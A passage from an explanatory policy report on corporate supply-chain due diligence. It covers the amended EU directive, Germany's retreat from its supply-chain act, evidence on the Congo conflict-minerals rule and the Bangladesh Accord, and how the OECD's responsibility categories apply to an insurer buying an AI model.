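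When all these measures have failed, the company must stop making new contracts with the partner or extending existing ones. It must also suspend the part of the relationship connected with the harm, if the law governing the contract allows it. EU countries must make suspension possible under their own contract law, but they can't change a contract governed by New York law. If an enhanced action plan can reasonably be expected to succeed, the company must also adopt one. As long as that expectation lasts, the company will not face fines or liability merely for continuing to deal with the partner.

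Before suspending a business relationship, the company must consider whether doing so would cause manifestly more severe harm than the problem it found, for instance by putting a town out of work. If so, it can continue the relationship, but it must keep monitoring the problem and reconsider its decision from time to time. If it suspends the relationship, it must give reasonable notice and try to limit the harm to others.

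The amended directive does not oblige a company to end the relationship for good. The 2024 version did require this as a final step when the harm was severe and a further plan had no reasonable prospect of success. The German act is now stricter than the directive on this point. Germany could probably keep its rule, because the directive does not forbid member states to depart from its provisions on suspension.

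### What Omnibus I removed

Directive (EU) 2026/470, part of a package of amendments called Omnibus I, made the cuts described here. An earlier law in the same package had already postponed the start by a year. Noerr compares the old and new thresholds, and the table adds the other main changes.

| Provision | 2024 directive | Amended directive |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | More than 1,000 | More than 5,000 |
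| Worldwide turnover | More than €450 million | More than €1.5 billion |
| Last resort with a harmful partner | Suspend, then end the relationship if the harm is severe | Suspend |
| Regular review of the measures | Every year | Every five years |
| Civil liability | Common EU rule | National law |
| Upper limit for fines | At least 5% of worldwide turnover | 3% of worldwide turnover |
| First companies must comply | July 2027 | July 2029 |

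Member states have until 26 July 2028 to pass laws implementing the amended directive, and companies must comply a year later (EAPIL, *EU Adopts Directive Amending the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive*, 2026). The rule on annual public statements has a separate timetable. The amendments removed a duty to adopt climate plans.

The higher thresholds exempt the most companies. Grabosch (2026), in a legal opinion for a German alliance of campaign groups, cites estimates that the amendments removed 70% of the companies the 2024 version would have covered. There is no official count.

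Victims lose most from the change to civil liability. Under the 2024 text, a company anywhere in the EU would have owed compensation if it intentionally or negligently failed in its duty to prevent or end harm and someone suffered damage as a result. It would not have been liable for damage that only its business partners caused. Now each country decides whether victims can bring such a claim. If a national court does hold a company liable, the directive still guarantees the victim full compensation, at least five years in which to sue, and a way to obtain evidence from the company. These guarantees do little for victims in a country that does not allow the claim.

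The 2024 text had also required courts to apply these liability rules even when foreign law would otherwise govern the case. Without that requirement, a European court will often judge an injury in a Congolese mine under Congolese law.

### Germany's retreat

In October 2025, the German government sent parliament its own bill to amend the act, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Lieferkettensorgfaltspflichtengesetzes* (Bundesregierung, 2025). The bill would abolish the yearly reports, retroactively to 2023. The other duties would continue, but only four of the 13 offences would remain: failing to take preventive measures, failing to take remedial action, failing to draw up or carry out a plan, and having no complaints procedure. The first three would apply only to human rights risks, so a company could not be fined for ignoring the act's separate rules on mercury or hazardous waste.

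Skipping the risk analysis would no longer lead to a fine either. This would also weaken the duty to take preventive measures, which begins when the company's analysis identifies a risk. A company that skipped the analysis could argue that it had identified no risk and so had no duty to prevent one. BAFA could still order the company to carry out the analysis and impose a penalty of up to €50,000 if it refused.

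In autumn 2025, before parliament had voted, the government instructed BAFA to stop reviewing company reports and to reserve fines for serious violations. DIHK's *Changes to the German Supply Chain Act*, a summary from the German chambers of commerce, confirms that the reviews have stopped. SEC staff had done much the same with the conflict minerals rule in 2017, so in both countries officials relieved companies of duties that the legislature had not repealed.

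BAFA has also lost much of its capacity to investigate. The unit responsible for the act should have 101 staff, but only 83 posts were filled in August 2026, and only 38 of those were for supply chain checks. ZDFheute's *Lieferkettengesetz unter Druck* obtained these figures from the economics ministry, which supervises BAFA. ZDFheute also saw an internal letter in which the ministry welcomed the use of the unit's staff for other work. Two people were running all eight of the unit's sections. Van Rinsum (2026), in *Pflichten für Unternehmen*, also reported that staff shortages and instructions from above were restricting BAFA's work. The pending bill's plan to end the reports does not explain the empty posts, since the Bundesregierung states in the bill that this change would not reduce the number of staff BAFA needs.

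In July 2026 the governing coalition went further and agreed to adopt the EU directive "one to one", including its thresholds. About 150 companies in Germany would remain under the law, according to *Reformpaket der Koalition* (van Rinsum, 2026). Grabosch calculated that such a change would release about 95% of the 4,800 to 5,200 companies now covered, leaving around 250. On either estimate, an insurer with 2,000 employees would no longer be covered.

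Opponents argue that Germany may not do this. Grabosch relies on a principle in human rights and environmental law that legislators may lower existing protection only under strict conditions of proportionality. The directive also states that it is not a reason to reduce the protection that national law already provides. But the amended version adds that this does not stop member states from adjusting their existing due diligence laws, "in particular their scope", to match the directive. This addition seems written for Germany's case, and it leaves opponents relying mainly on the broader principle.

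None of these changes had become law by early December 2026. ZDFheute reported that the Bundestag held a first reading of the bill in January but had not voted on it by August. On 8 December, Koch (2026) reported in *Lieferkettengesetz* that the government was still working on weakening the act. The 2021 text therefore still applies, including the duty to report, even though BAFA no longer reviews the reports.

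### The dispute over the cuts

Business groups object to the cost of both reporting and due diligence. DIHK, which represents the chambers of commerce, stated in *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Lieferkettensorgfaltspflichtengesetzes (LkSG)* (2025) that the great majority of companies wanted noticeable relief from the due diligence duties as well. The chemical industry's association, VCI (2025), welcomed the plan to punish only "massive" human rights violations. The National Regulatory Control Council, which reviews the cost of German bills, complained in an opinion attached to the government's draft that the German act puts companies in Germany at a disadvantage wherever it demands more than EU law. It urged the government to adopt the directive's narrower scope immediately.

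The government expects that abolishing the reports would save companies only €4.1 million a year in total, or about €800 for each of the 5,200 that have to report. It assumes that even a company with high risks spends only 30 hours on each report. If these figures are right, either most of the burden comes from duties that the bill keeps, or companies' complaints about reporting are exaggerated. The council accepted the method behind the estimates, though it noted that business associations had only half a day to comment on the bill.

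Small suppliers complain that although the German act does not apply to a workshop with 50 employees, the workshop's customers may all send it questionnaires and ask it to sign their codes of conduct. Raising the threshold means fewer customers have to ask, but it also exempts large companies that are able to do the work. The amended directive already contains narrower solutions, such as limits on requests for information and the rule that the buyer normally pays for audits.

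Some critics also fear that these laws may harm the people they are supposed to help. iwd's *Vereinfachtes Lieferkettengesetz geht in die richtige Richtung*, from an employer-funded economic institute, warns that companies may buy less from developing countries where supply chains are hard to monitor. It says this effect "in part" explains a 22% fall in German goods imports from such countries in 2023, the act's first year. A comparison of two years cannot show how much of the fall the act caused. The concern is reasonable, because leaving a difficult country is often easier than improving conditions there. It is one reason why both laws treat suspension as a late step.

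Defenders of the laws reply that duties without publicity or penalties will have little effect. BNW (2025), an association of businesses that favour stricter sustainability rules, called the end of reporting and the reduction in fines an unacceptable step backwards. Public reports let journalists, customers and trade unions check what a company claims to have done, which matters more when the authority has few inspectors. The government's 2020 survey also supports this view, because most large companies did not meet the standard while it was voluntary.

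The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which tracks companies' human rights records, argues that the common liability rule the EU removed made the law clearer for companies as well as victims. Without it, a company that operates in ten EU countries may face ten different rules on when it must pay damages.

Koch reports that the campaign groups Germanwatch, Misereor and Oxfam have asked the German government to add civil liability to the act, so that workers abroad could claim damages in German courts more easily. Workers could then pursue a company without depending on an agency that takes its instructions from a minister.

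## What these laws have achieved

Most of the evidence on these laws comes from the US conflict minerals rule. No company has yet had to comply with the EU directive, and the German act has applied for less than four years. Violence in eastern Congo did not fall after Congress passed Section 1502, and many buyers responded at first by leaving the region. One large study reaches a more favourable conclusion. The clearest success came in Bangladesh's clothing factories, where buyers signed a binding contract to make the buildings safe.

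### Violence in eastern Congo after 2010

Section 1502 required GAO to assess whether the rule was promoting peace. In its final report under this mandate, published in October 2024, GAO found no evidence that the rule had reduced violence in eastern Congo, and linked it to a spread of violence around small-scale gold mines.

GAO divided the region into 90 territories and cities. For every month from July 2004 to December 2022, it recorded whether each had seen at least one battle, explosion or attack on civilians, using Armed Conflict Location and Event Data (ACLED), a database that draws on news reports and local monitors. GAO then compared the places most exposed to the law with the rest, before and after July 2010, when Congress passed it. The most exposed places were three provinces where Congo's president, Joseph Kabila, banned small-scale mining from September 2010 to March 2011, plus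 any other territory with a mine on the US State Department's 2011 map of conflict mining zones. GAO also controlled for rainfall, metal prices, nearby fighting, lasting differences between territories, and events that affected the whole region, such as elections.

The method assumes that without the law, violence in the two groups would have changed in parallel. Their trends before 2010 were broadly similar, which supports the assumption but cannot prove it. If the law also pushed fighting into the less exposed territories, the comparison understates the harm.

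GAO found no statistically significant change overall in how often violence occurred, but it linked the rule to more violence in territories with gold mines. Before the law, exposed territories with gold mines had at least one violent event in about 14% of months. For a territory with the average number of gold mines, about 75, GAO linked the rule to a 69% increase in that share, or roughly ten percentage points. The likelihood of a battle about doubled. GAO found no consistent effect around mines for tin, tantalum and tungsten (the 3T metals). When it grouped territories by their number of 3T mines, however, those with the fewest and the most had become less violent than those with none.

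The gold result held when GAO left out data from a local monitoring project that began in 2017 and soon supplied much of ACLED's data, and when GAO ended the analysis in 2016. It was weaker for battles once GAO let each territory follow its own long-term trend. GAO separately compared each of eight neighbouring countries with a weighted mix of other poor countries that had resembled it before 2010. The rule probably had no effect in the neighbouring countries.

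The SEC disputed much of this. It argued that GAO was blaming the rule for consequences of the act, and for events such as Kabila's mining ban that the SEC had not ordered. It also criticised ACLED's data and accused GAO of citing studies selectively. GAO replied that companies and governments had begun reacting as soon as Congress acted, so a count that started with the first filings in 2014 would miss much of the effect. It ran further tests, which did not materially change its findings, and revised its wording to describe associations rather than causes. GAO therefore measured the effect of everything the law set off, and its results cannot isolate the effect of the filings.

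Experts told GAO that they would not have expected disclosure alone to reduce violence much. Land disputes, ethnic tension, corruption and interference by neighbouring states also feed the conflict, and armed groups have sources of income other than minerals. In 2022, UN investigators reported that M23 was earning an average of $27,000 a month by taxing people who carried goods through one crossing into Uganda. But mineral money still matters, as M23 later took $800,000 a month from Rubaya's coltan, about 30 times what it had earned at the crossing.

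Four people who had worked on GAO's report later published their own version of the analysis, *The Dodd-Frank Act's Persistent Effect on Violence* (Rockmore, Rudstein and colleagues, 2026). They again found no reduction in violence up to 2022, a spread of conflict across territories with gold mines, and no measurable effect around 3T mines. The two studies share most of their data and design, so the second adds little independent confirmation.

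### How buyers left the region

Companies did not wait for the SEC to write its rule. In 2011, two industry coalitions announced that they had stopped buying from smelters that could not prove their minerals did not fund the conflict. Their members included Apple, HP, Dell, Microsoft, Motorola and Nokia. The Malaysia Smelting Corporation, which had bought up to 80% of eastern Congo's tin, then stopped buying from the country, as Stoop, Verpoorten and van der Windt (2018) recount in *More legislation, more violence?*

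Most buyers could easily stop buying Congolese metal. Congo supplied a tiny share of the world's tin, tungsten and gold, and even for coltan there were enough other sources. Buyers who stayed had to document a long supply chain and risked bad publicity if the documents were wrong, while the law placed no burden on those who left.

Official exports of the 3T metals fell sharply between 2010 and 2012. Smuggling could explain part of the fall, but satellite images showed that forest clearing had slowed around 3T mines and not around gold mines, which suggests that people were also digging less. Chinese buyers, whom the US law did not affect, kept buying 3T minerals at a very large discount. Up to 16% of Congo's population depends on small-scale mining, so the loss of customers affected people well beyond the mines.

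In its letter to President Trump, the House Financial Services Committee traces the phrase "Africa-free" to 2015 testimony by Rwanda's minister in charge of mining. Rwanda exports these metals, so it had an interest in complaining that buyers were avoiding the region, but the record from 2011 supports the complaint. Buyers' withdrawal was neither complete nor permanent. In 2023, nearly half of the companies that inquired into the origin of their metal concluded that some may have come from Congo or its neighbours.

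### What the withdrawal did to people near the mines

*Resource Cursed or Policy Cursed?* (Parker and Vadheim, 2017) uses the economist Mancur Olson's idea of the "stationary bandit" to explain how cutting off an armed group's income can make it more violent. A group that controls a mine and taxes it regularly has a reason to let the miners keep working. If the mine stops paying, the group may loot villages instead, or fight another group for a mine that still pays. Gold mines still paid, because gold is easy to smuggle and much of Congo's goes to jewellery markets in the Middle East and Asia that the rule does not cover.

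To test this, Parker and Vadheim compared exposed and less exposed territories before and after the law, using data from 2004 to 2012. They found more looting of civilians and a shift of battles towards gold-mining territories. Stoop and colleagues quote Parker and Vadheim's estimate that the probability of looting rose by at least 143%. The study covers barely two years after the law, and its 659 mines were probably the easier ones for surveyors to reach. The effects of the American law are also hard to separate from those of Kabila's ban, which hit many of the same places within weeks.

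Stoop and colleagues repeated the comparison with 2,282 mines and extended it to 2015. They found that in territories with an average number of gold mines, battles became 44% more frequent after the law, looting 51% and violence against civilians 28%. Kabila's ban ended in March 2011, so it is unlikely to explain all the harm in the later years, though its effects could have lasted. The larger sample makes it less likely that the first result came from an unrepresentative selection of mines.

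Bloem's *Good Intentions Gone Bad?* (2023) examined Africa's Great Lakes region using data up to 2016. According to GAO's summary, he concluded that the law roughly doubled the probability of conflict in Congo. He also found that employment at 3T mines fell by 42% to 51%, and suggested that unemployed miners had more reason to join armed groups. This explanation fits the figures, but nobody counted how many miners joined. The employment data come only from mines that survey teams visited, and violence may have determined where the teams could go.

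*Unintended consequences of economic sanctions for human rights* (Parker, Foltz and Elsea, 2016) estimated that the policy raised the probability of infant death in villages near the regulated deposits by at least 143 per cent. It also found suggestive evidence that mothers were using less health care for their babies, as one would expect where a boycott had removed people's wages. Exposure to fighting and other differences between villages near mines and elsewhere may also have changed after 2010. The study included only children born before 2013, so it covers only the boycott's first years, when it was strictest, and the estimate should not be read as the rule's effect today.

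### Evidence that the rule helped

The main favourable study measures the rule's effect from a later date. In *The Real Effects of Supply Chain Transparency Regulation*, Baik, Even-Tov and colleagues (2024) argue that the rule could only work after companies had started to file in 2014 and had learned who their smelters were. They divided Africa into about 10,000 squares, each 55 kilometres across, and tracked conflict in them from 2010 to 2019. They compared conflict before and after the filings began, between countries under the rule and other African countries, and between squares with and without mines. Conflict in the mining areas of the countries under the rule fell by about 35% relative to other regions.

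They also found signs of how this might have happened. The share of certified smelters in companies' supply chains rose between 2014 and 2018. Companies moved further towards certified smelters when more people downloaded their filings, which suggests the companies cared about their reputation. After a smelter obtained its certificate, more SEC-filing companies bought from it, directly or through suppliers. These findings are evidence that publicity changed purchasing, although a certificate does not prove that the ore was clean, as the coltan from Rubaya shows.

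Rockmore and colleagues object that the study's data begin in 2010, the year Congress passed the law, so most of the "before" period comes after the law passed and includes the boycott and the violence that followed. A later fall in violence could be partly a recovery from harm the law caused. The 35% figure also covers ten countries, so it does not show what happened in Congo alone. It relies on the locations of large industrial mines, whereas armed groups in Congo interfere more with small ones.

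In a separate test on small mines in eastern Congo, Baik and colleagues found that conflict fell after 2014 where 3T mines were common. They also found weak evidence that it rose where gold mines were common. The rival studies' results for gold are therefore in the same direction, but their results for the 3T metals conflict. Both 3T results could be right if the law's passage did damage in 2011 and the slow work of tracing and certification later undid some of it. Nobody has yet convincingly separated the two phases.

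Evidence from the mines gives some support to this reading. A 2020 study in GAO's report compared mining communities that had tracing schemes with similar ones that did not. Households in communities with schemes reported less interference by undisciplined soldiers and more visits by state mining inspectors, though they did not feel safer. Researchers who visited 829 mines between 2021 and 2023 found armed groups, army units or criminal networks interfering at 55% of gold sites and 35% of 3T sites. This may be because tracing schemes cover 3T far better than gold, but the two kinds of mine also differ in value and location. The gains can also vanish quickly. In December 2023, UN investigators reported that due diligence for the 3T metals had collapsed in one territory of North Kivu, the province that includes Rubaya.

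### What companies found out about their metal

The rule was also meant to inform companies and the public, and how well it has done so is easier to measure. GAO examined a random sample of 100 of the 1,017 filings made in 2023. It found that 63% of companies had formed a preliminary view of where their metal came from, up from 49% in 2015. Most then investigated further and became less certain of the origin.

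| Company's conclusion in 2023 | After the first inquiry | After due diligence |
|---|---|---|
| Some metal may come from Congo or a neighbour | 47% | 33% |
| None comes from there | 15% | 0% |
| All is recycled or scrap | 1% | 0% |
| Could not determine the origin | 33% | 62% |
| No clear conclusion | 4% | 5% |

All these figures have a margin of error of up to ten percentage points. In the previous year's filings, GAO estimated the share of companies that could not determine the origin after investigating at 53%, so the apparent rise to 62% may be chance. But there is no sign of improvement after ten rounds of reports.

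Only 15% of the companies that did due diligence said they could determine whether their metal had financed an armed group, which is the question that matters most to people in Congo. All of them said it had not. A reader who wanted to avoid the worst buyers would learn almost nothing from these reports. Some smelters have left the audit schemes, and one industry source told GAO that buyers may be pressing them less to take part.

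There is little research on other disclosure laws, and the findings are mixed. Maciá (2023), in *Mandatory Disclosure for Ethical Supply Chains*, notes that few studies have tested whether such laws put pressure on companies. Guoman She of HKU Business School studied a California law that requires companies to disclose how they deal with abuses by their suppliers. The companies increased their due diligence, and their suppliers' human rights performance improved. The effect was stronger where campaign groups and socially conscious shareholders were pressing the company, which again suggests that disclosure needs people who pay attention to it.

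*Migration of Global Supply Chains*, a conference paper, found that after countries introduced laws requiring companies to report on environmental and social matters, the companies chose more new suppliers in places with weaker enforcement and less public information. The authors interpret this as a way of moving problems out of sight. Like the shift to gold in Congo, the finding suggests that a law can improve the part of a market it covers while the harm moves elsewhere.

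### The record of duties to act

Laws that oblige companies to act have produced little evidence of whether they work. In 2023, the German act's first year, BAFA made almost 500 checks and received about 40 complaints but imposed no fines. The absence of fines could mean that companies complied or that the authority was lenient, and the number of checks does not measure conditions at suppliers.

In the best-known German case, lorry drivers from Georgia and Central Asia went on strike in 2023 at a motorway stop in Gräfenhausen, near Frankfurt, because a Polish haulage group had not paid them. BAFA, which enforces Germany's supply-chain act, questioned German companies whose goods the group had carried, and the drivers eventually received money. The act gave BAFA a reason to contact these companies even though they had no contract with the drivers. But the strikers had also blocked valuable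 cargo and drawn national press attention, so it is hard to tell how much the act contributed to the payment.

French courts have so far spent much of their time on procedure and on the quality of companies' plans. Campaign groups sued the oil company TotalEnergies in 2019 over its projects in Uganda and Tanzania. The parties argued for two years about which court should hear the case. In February 2023, a Paris judge ruled the claim inadmissible because it differed from the formal notice the groups had sent beforehand. By then, no court had decided whether the company's precautions were good enough.

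A trade union had more success against La Poste, the French postal company, in a case prompted by the treatment of undocumented workers at its subcontractors. In December 2023, the Paris court ordered La Poste to draw up a more precise map of its risks, check subcontractors against it, consult unions about its complaints system and monitor the results. An appeal court upheld the order in 2025. But the judges refused to dictate particular safeguards, leaving that choice to the company. The ruling shows that a court can reject a vague plan, which gives other companies a reason to write better ones. The case did not test whether the subcontractors' workers are better off.

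### The Bangladesh Accord

In April 2013, the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Auditors for Western buyers had visited at least one of the factories inside, but their checks did not cover the building's structure. Within weeks, clothing brands began to sign the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with two international trade union federations, and more than 200 brands eventually joined.

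The Accord was a five-year contract. Independent engineers inspected about 1,600 factories for fire, electrical and structural dangers and published what they found. Each factory then had to follow a repair plan with deadlines. The brands promised to make sure factories could afford the repairs, for instance through loans, higher prices or steady orders. They also had to stop buying from factories that refused to cooperate, so a factory that ignored the engineers could lose many customers at once.

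The Accord also bound the brands. If a brand failed to do its part, the unions could take it to arbitration and ask a national court to enforce the award. The unions brought two cases and settled both, with one brand agreeing to pay more than $2 million, mostly for repairs. By 2018, according to the Accord itself, factories had fixed more than four-fifths of the dangers found in the first inspections. Public outrage and government action after Rana Plaza would have led to some of those repairs anyway, and there is no comparable group of factories outside the Accord to show how many. Still, an engineer can check whether a fire door exists, so the count is more informative than a company's account of its own diligence.

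The best experimental evidence comes from a parallel scheme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which was set up by mainly North American buyers and did not give unions a right to arbitration. Laura Boudreau, an economist at Columbia University, worked with its 29 buyers and 84 of their suppliers. Bangladeshi law already required factories to have safety committees of workers and managers, but many ignored it. The Alliance enforced the requirement first at a randomly chosen group of factories and later at the rest. Because the order was random, later differences between the groups can be attributed to enforcement.

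The chosen factories complied better with the law, their committees did more, and measures of safety improved somewhat. Boudreau found no harm to wages, employment or productivity. Better-managed factories gained the most. The experiment supports only the narrow claim that buyers can get suppliers to obey a specific law by checking compliance and insisting on it. It did not test the Accord's contract, and every factory in it already belonged to a programme that could cut it off from its customers.

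### Why pressure worked in some places

The factories in Bangladesh could not easily replace the buyers who were pressing them, but in Congo, Chinese traders bought the tin at a discount and smugglers took the gold to Dubai. A group of buyers has leverage only over sellers who need its business, and a law that covers one set of customers can divert the worst products to others. Similarly, an AI developer under pressure from regulated buyers could respond by selling more to everyone else.

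The results also depended on how easily companies could leave their suppliers. After 2010, a phone maker could remove its legal and reputational risk by dropping a whole region, whether or not the mine it had used was clean. Under the Accord, a brand that wanted to keep buying from Bangladesh had to help pay for factory repairs, and it had to drop a factory only if the factory refused them. The German act and the EU directive adopt part of this design by requiring companies to try improvement before suspension, but neither requires buyers to commit money jointly.

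The Accord dealt with faults that were easier to verify and fix. Its engineers could inspect a cracked column, specify a repair and return to check the work. A smelter's auditor has to infer from papers whether a militia taxed a road hundreds of miles away, and the smelter can't remove the militia. Bangladesh's government also controlled its territory, whereas even a well-funded accord for Congolese mines would have had to send its inspectors past M23's roadblocks.

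## Does buying AI connect the customer to the developer's risks?

Under international standards, what a company should do about a harm depends on how it is involved in that harm. A clothing brand whose shirts came from a collapsed factory cannot easily deny a connection with the factory. An insurer's connection with an AI developer is less clear, because the insurer buys access to one finished model, while the most serious dangers may come from models it never uses. The insurer is responsible for its own claims decisions, and it has a connection with the workers who prepared the model's training data. It probably has no connection with a weapon that another customer builds. The argument that its fees help cause the dangers of the next model is the hardest to assess, but it mostly fails for an ordinary subscriber.

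### Cause, contribute and directly linked

The OECD defined the three degrees of involvement in its 2018 guidance, and its AI guidance of 2026 uses almost the same words.

| Degree | Test | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Its own activities are enough to produce the harm | Stop or prevent the harm, and remedy what has already happened |
| Contribute | Its activities produce the harm together with those of others, or lead, help or encourage someone else to do it | Stop or prevent its contribution, help with the remedy, and use leverage to reduce the harm that remains |
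| Directly linked | It did neither, but a business relationship connects the harm with its products, services or operations | Use leverage to get the responsible company to prevent or reduce the harm |

"Activities" include failures to act. An employer that refuses to hire women causes discrimination, since nobody else has to do anything for the harm to occur.

A contribution must be "substantial", which excludes minor or trivial ones. To judge this, the OECD considers how far the company's conduct raised the risk, whether the company could or should have foreseen the harm, and whether it did anything to make the harm less likely. One of its examples is a retailer that restricts subcontracting and sets a delivery date it knows from past orders to be unrealistic. If the factory then imposes excessive overtime, the retailer may have contributed. But a company does not necessarily contribute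 just by having a business relationship, or by helping to create the general conditions in which harm is possible.

A direct link requires much less, and the buyer needs no contract with the wrongdoer. A manufacturer whose products contain cobalt mined by children can be directly linked to the child labour, even if a smelter and a trader stand between it and the mine. Roel Nieuwenkamp chaired the negotiations on the 2011 version of the OECD's Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, the standard behind the due diligence guidance. He explained in a note that causality plays no part in a direct link (OECD, 2014). A buyer whose own conduct helped bring about the harm has caused or contributed to it.

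The distinction matters to victims because a company that contributed to a harm should help to put it right, according to its share of the responsibility, while a company that is only linked to the harm may offer a remedy but does not have to. If a linked company knows about the harm and takes no reasonable steps for long enough, its inaction may come to count as a contribution.

These categories come from voluntary standards and do not settle who is liable in court, where national law applies its own tests.

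### What the link has to connect

Some banks had described themselves as only "indirectly linked" to harm done by their borrowers, according to BankTrack's *OECD releases letters clarifying banks’ human rights responsibilities*. The United Nations human rights office responded that a company either has a direct link to a harm or has no link at all. Nieuwenkamp agreed, and added that the negotiators had chosen the word "directly" to exclude very loose associations.

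The UN human rights office, OHCHR, gave more detailed advice in 2017, when BankTrack, a group that campaigns on bank lending, asked how the Guiding Principles apply to banks. It said that a loan creates a business relationship but does not automatically link the bank to everything the borrower does. The harm itself must be linked to the financial product or service the bank provided. The advice was about banks and their clients, but OHCHR noted that many of the same considerations would apply to suppliers.

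When discussing suppliers, the OECD negotiators considered a shoe brand whose supplier also makes T-shirts for another customer in a different factory. The brand is linked to any harm in the production of its shoes, however many tiers away in the supply chain, but not to harm in the production of the T-shirts. By the same reasoning, a customer that bought only language models from an AI developer would have no link to worker injuries in a robotics business the developer also ran.

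The shoe brand still has a small responsibility regarding the T-shirt factory, because a separate paragraph of the 2011 Guidelines asks companies to encourage their suppliers, where practicable, to behave responsibly. This is much weaker than due diligence, because the brand does not have to look for harm in the T-shirt factory or try to end it.

### The insurer's system rejects valid claims

Suppose the insurer lets the model refuse claims without staff review, and the model wrongly refuses claims from people with foreign names. The insurer chose to rely on the model and turned its output into refusals, so on an ordinary reading the insurer causes the harm. It might object that its own activities were not enough to cause the harm, since the bias came from the developer's training. Even then, it has at least contributed, and in practice it must still do much the same, stopping the refusals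 and paying the claims. It also cannot leave the matter to its supplier, since the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights holds that a company's responsibility extends to AI systems it uses but did not develop.

The developer's involvement depends largely on what it could foresee. The OECD's AI guidance describes a scenario in which a company sells software for monitoring workers that can flag those who often criticise their employer. A customer with a record of unlawful union busting uses it to decide whom to dismiss. The seller has contributed to the harm because the product's intended use was likely to do damage, its safeguards were inadequate and the customer's record was a warning. In a variation, the customer is an academic institution that obtains the software to study productivity but also uses it to monitor its own staff without their consent. The seller has not contributed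 in this case, because neither the stated purpose nor the customer gave it reason to expect the abuse.

A developer that sells a general-purpose model to a reputable insurer looks more like the seller that supplied the academics. The developer would be in a worse position if it knew that the model's assessments of people depended on their names and still sold the model for handling claims.

### The workers who labelled the data

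Developers pay people to sort, describe or rate examples so that a model can learn from them. This work, called data labelling, can harm the people who do it. In another of the OECD's scenarios, a company developing a system to detect a form of skin cancer buys labelled images from a firm whose workers review thousands of pictures, some of them graphic. Many of the workers report damage to their mental health, and the firm gives them no support. The OECD concludes that the company buying the images is directly linked to this harm but has not contributed to it. If the company keeps buying and does nothing to reduce the harm, it may become a contributor.

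The OECD's scenario ends with the developer that bought the labels. The insurer is one stage further away because it buys a model from that developer. But the cobalt example suggests that an extra stage does not remove the link. The labels shaped the model, and the insurer uses the model to provide its service. The insurer should therefore press the developer to ensure that the labellers are protected, though it need not compensate them.

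Distance from the labelling firm matters more when the question is whether the insurer's inaction has become a contribution. The skin cancer company pays the firm directly and may be one of its main customers. The insurer's inaction has far less effect than that company's on how the firm treats its staff, so it would take much longer to count as a contribution, if it ever did.

The insurer would also have to know whose labels went into the model it uses. If the workers had labelled pictures only for an image generator that the insurer doesn't use, their case would resemble that of the T-shirt factory. A developer that pools data from many firms makes the labels hard to trace, just as a smelter makes ore hard to trace by mixing it from many mines. The insurer may learn that the developer used a harmful labelling firm but be unable to tell which models used that firm's labels.

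Under international standards, a buyer's responsibility extends beyond how it uses the AI. The buyer can also be linked to harm from a developer's work, including data labelling, if that harm arises in making or supplying the AI it uses.

### Another customer builds a weapon

Suppose that a different customer uses the same model to help design a biological weapon. The developer may well have contributed to the harm if it had reason to expect such misuse and released the model without adequate safeguards. In the OECD's view, a seller's involvement in harm after a sale can often be traced to unaddressed dangers in the product's design or to high-risk users. The OECD's AI guidance includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks in its examples of high-risk uses.

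The insurer is linked to the weapon only if the weapon is connected with the insurer's claims service. In the shoe and cobalt examples, the harm happens while someone is making what the buyer uses, whereas the weapon comes from a separate sale after the model was finished. One could argue that the weapon is still connected because both customers use the same model, while the shoes and the T-shirts came from separate factories. But a closer comparison is a factory that sells identical boots to a hiking shop and a militia. What the militia does in its boots has nothing to do with the shop's products, and by that reasoning the insurer has no link to the weapon.

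The answer changes if the weapon's designer reached the model through the insurer. If the insurer offered its policyholders a chatbot built on the model, and someone used it to design a weapon, the harm would be connected with the insurer's own service. The insurer might also have contributed to the harm if it had switched off the developer's safeguards.

One could also argue that the insurer is connected to the weapon because its payments made the model profitable to release. This argument doesn't depend on who used the model, and it is stronger for models that don't exist yet.

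### Paying for the next model

The argument from funding applies the standards by analogy, and it goes roughly like this:

1. Customers' payments help a developer to train more capable models and keep up with its rivals.
2. Training and releasing those models creates a risk of catastrophe.
3. Customers can foresee this risk.
4. The prospect of more payments gives the developer an incentive to take it.
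5. A company that gives another company an incentive to do harm contributes to the harm.

If all this is right, the insurer is contributing to a potential catastrophe and should stop. The OECD has neither accepted nor rejected this argument. Its AI guidance is deliberately "risk-agnostic", meaning it sets out a method without recommendations for particular risks. Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* reports that trade unions and campaign groups criticised this choice, although the unions were worried about labour rights rather than catastrophe.

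The claim about revenue is fairly safe, since revenue pays for staff and computing power, and the expectation of more attracts investors. The OECD treats money as an input to AI, grouping banks, venture capital funds and other providers of capital with the suppliers of data and hardware. It suggests that investors question the companies they fund and, if other methods fail, consider selling their stakes. But it classes customers as users, and its classification doesn't count paying for a service as providing capital. Customers are also far from the only source of money. By the OECD's figures, venture capital funds put about $147 billion into AI in 2024.

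People dispute how likely a catastrophe is, but the argument does not need certainty, because due diligence covers potential harm as well as actual harm. Customers would also struggle to claim they did not know of the danger after the heads of three leading developers publicly warned of the risk of extinction in 2023. But the retailer in the OECD's overtime example knew specifically that its own deadline was unrealistic. The insurer would be in a similar position if it learned that its developer had skipped a particular safety test. It can infer much less about what its own supplier will do from a general warning about the industry.

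The weakest part of the argument is the claim about incentives. OHCHR advises that a business relationship does not normally count as an incentive to do harm. The company must have taken a specific action or decision that pushed its partner towards the harm. In OHCHR's example, a bank advises a client to cut costs on a construction project in a way that makes nearby communities much more likely to lose their livelihoods. In an OECD example, an investor on the board of a steel plant votes against equipment that would have kept polluted water out of the local supply.

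An AI customer could do something comparable by insisting that a developer release a model before finishing its safety tests, or by promising a large sum in advance on condition that the model is released before a rival's. A company that did this would run a real risk of contributing to harm. An insurer that pays the list price for an existing model does neither of these things.

Supporters of the argument might have a stronger case if they claimed that customers facilitate harm, rather than that they create incentives for it. According to OHCHR, a bank may facilitate harm if it knew or should have known of a risk connected with a client or project and did nothing to get the client to reduce it. If the bank takes reasonable steps, it is in principle only linked to the harm. An insurer that understood the dangers of AI and never mentioned them to its supplier might meet the first condition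 for facilitation, knowing of a risk and failing to act. Facilitation also has to make the harm easier in some real way, so the size of the insurer's payment still matters.

**Three objections**

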